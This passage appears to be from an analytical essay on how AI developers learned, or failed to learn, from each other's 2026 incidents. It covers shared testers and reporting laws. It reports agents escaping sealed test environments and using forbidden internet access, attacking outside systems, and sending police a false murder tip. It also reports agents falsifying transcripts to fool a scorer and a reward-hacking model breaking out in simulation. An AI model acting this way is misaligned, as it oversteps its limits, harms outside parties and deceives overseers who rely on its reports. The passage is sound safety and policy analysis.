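Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

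The search continued for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In October, it disclosed less serious cases from the same review. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes one in which a model told to try example tasks on web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

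In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. Meta disclosed a case on August 5, and Google disclosed one in September. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having started a chain of searches, but timing alone can't establish why a company looked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern.

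The link between the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents is still good evidence that companies can learn from each other's failures even when the causes differ. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment, while Anthropic's went through an open connection that OpenAI's repair would not have closed. But Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident that models under test might reach real systems, so it knew what to search for.

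Lessons can also fail to spread inside a single company. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. These teams worked at the same company and used the same methods, so methodological diversity did not cause the delay.

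### A testing company in common

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Because of a misunderstanding between them, neither company knew that the environments were connected to the internet. Meta's and Google's cases also involved Irregular. Developers with different safety methods can therefore be exposed to the same mistake through a shared supplier.

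Sharing a supplier also makes a repeated mistake easier to recognize and repair. Suppose each testing company has a 10 percent chance of leaving internet access open by mistake. If four developers use the same tester, there is a 10 percent chance that all four are exposed. If they use four testers that make mistakes independently, there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one developer is exposed. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.4 either way. But with a shared tester, one discovery can lead to a repair for all four developers, while separate testers would each have to find their own mistake.

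As with shared methods, a shared tester is safer if one exposed developer could cause a catastrophe, and separate testers are safer if the main fear is that every developer will be exposed at once. If harm adds up across developers, a shared tester is better provided it promptly tells all its customers about a mistake. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and its April one for three, even though the environments came from the same company. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three incidents within two days and notified Irregular on July 27.

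Anthropic responded by asking every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow the same practices, rather than by looking for testers that work differently from one another. Testers should verify before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, monitor the test as it runs and confirm that the task is possible. These precautions are compatible with almost any method of training a model.

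### Who has to report, and to whom

Sidhu and colleagues describe the main reporting laws. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to public authorities. These include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The definition does not include near misses.

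California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the kinds of incident the law covers involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, even if no one is harmed, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

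On this wording, Anthropic's incidents appear to fall outside California's law, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no sign of models pursuing goals of their own. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated because they believed the test's scorer would read them. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived the developer and whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Two of the year's most informative incidents may therefore have reached other developers only because companies chose to publish them.

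Under these laws, companies report to a government. Competitors learn from a report only if the authority passes the lesson on, which may not happen. The warning from Davis-Besse, for example, never reached other reactor operators. In October the US administration told AI companies to notify those affected by their models' actions and to fix the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. That helps the organizations whose systems a model entered, but not rival developers.

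Deadlines also limit what a first report can explain. Anthropic reported the two faults in its models a month after its first disclosure, and METR published its findings on OpenAI's case five weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement. The European Commission allows for this by asking for a likely cause at first and a definitive one in a final report. An authority that shared only first reports would spread explanations that companies later revise.

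Companies can exchange information directly, as members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to do in 2025, or they can let an outsider examine several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents used inside those companies. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log such events systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems that its employees have.

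An investigator who works with several developers can notice a pattern without showing one company's secrets to another. But the developers have to invite the investigator in. METR acknowledges that while editing its report on OpenAI, it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this influenced some judgment calls but that it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, as would a rule requiring outside investigations after incidents above a certain severity.

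### What common reports can recover

Supporters of diversity can reply that developers need common reports far more than common methods. The events of 2026 support them on several points. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and strengthen its test environments. Anthropic then used details OpenAI had published to build simulated versions of the Hugging Face incident and test its own models on them, all within about six weeks.

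Comparing the detailed reports also shows that the incidents often involved a model that was stuck on its task, which a count of incidents would hide. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model had been unable to reach its intended target. Both companies concluded that a model with no legitimate way to finish a task is more likely to look for an illegitimate one. OpenAI now trains models to stop safely in that situation, and any developer of AI agents can test for the same weakness.

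A form could record much of this: whether the task was possible, whether the environment was open or sealed, what the model believed about it, which safeguards were off and how many similar runs ended without trouble. Some of these fields would distinguish incidents that look alike. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. The result resembled Anthropic's earlier incidents, but the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Sealing the environment would have defeated the test's purpose, so the institute needed a different remedy.

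Lessons about training are harder to transfer. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorized communication came from training that allowed agents to cooperate. A developer that never trains agents together can't tell from this whether its models are safe or would develop the same behavior in another way. Anthropic tested a related explanation by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing as severe. That result is useful to OpenAI because both companies train their models by rewarding success at tasks. It would be less useful to a developer that built systems without such rewards, as advocates of Scientist AI propose.

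Evidence that a safeguard works for one developer may not apply to another. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer whose models write out little of their reasoning, or reason in ways that people can't read, could learn almost nothing from that estimate about how well such monitoring would protect it, even if both developers used the same incident report form.

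Even complete reports may not show which difference between two developers mattered. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real, and only the newest stopped when it recognized that they were. But the models had faced different scenarios, so Anthropic warns against concluding that newer models behave better. A comparison between companies would be even less certain, because they also differ in their safety methods, training data and instructions.

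Developers can learn more from an incident by recreating it and changing one feature at a time. Anthropic is doing this with its own models, and several companies could run the same scenario on theirs to see which models repeat the failure. Finding out whether the safety method was responsible would require applying different methods to otherwise similar models, which costs far more than exchanging incident reports.

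A developer that uses a different method must also test a borrowed repair for itself. Suppose one company's repair lowers a failure rate from 20 to 2 in 10,000 test runs. By the rule of three, a second company would need about 15,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its own rate was no higher than 2 in 10,000. That is only about a tenth of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in its first search. Using different methods is therefore a small disadvantage when a failure can be reproduced safely in a test. The disadvantage is much larger when the failure appears only in real use, because the second company's customers would remain exposed while it accumulated its own experience.
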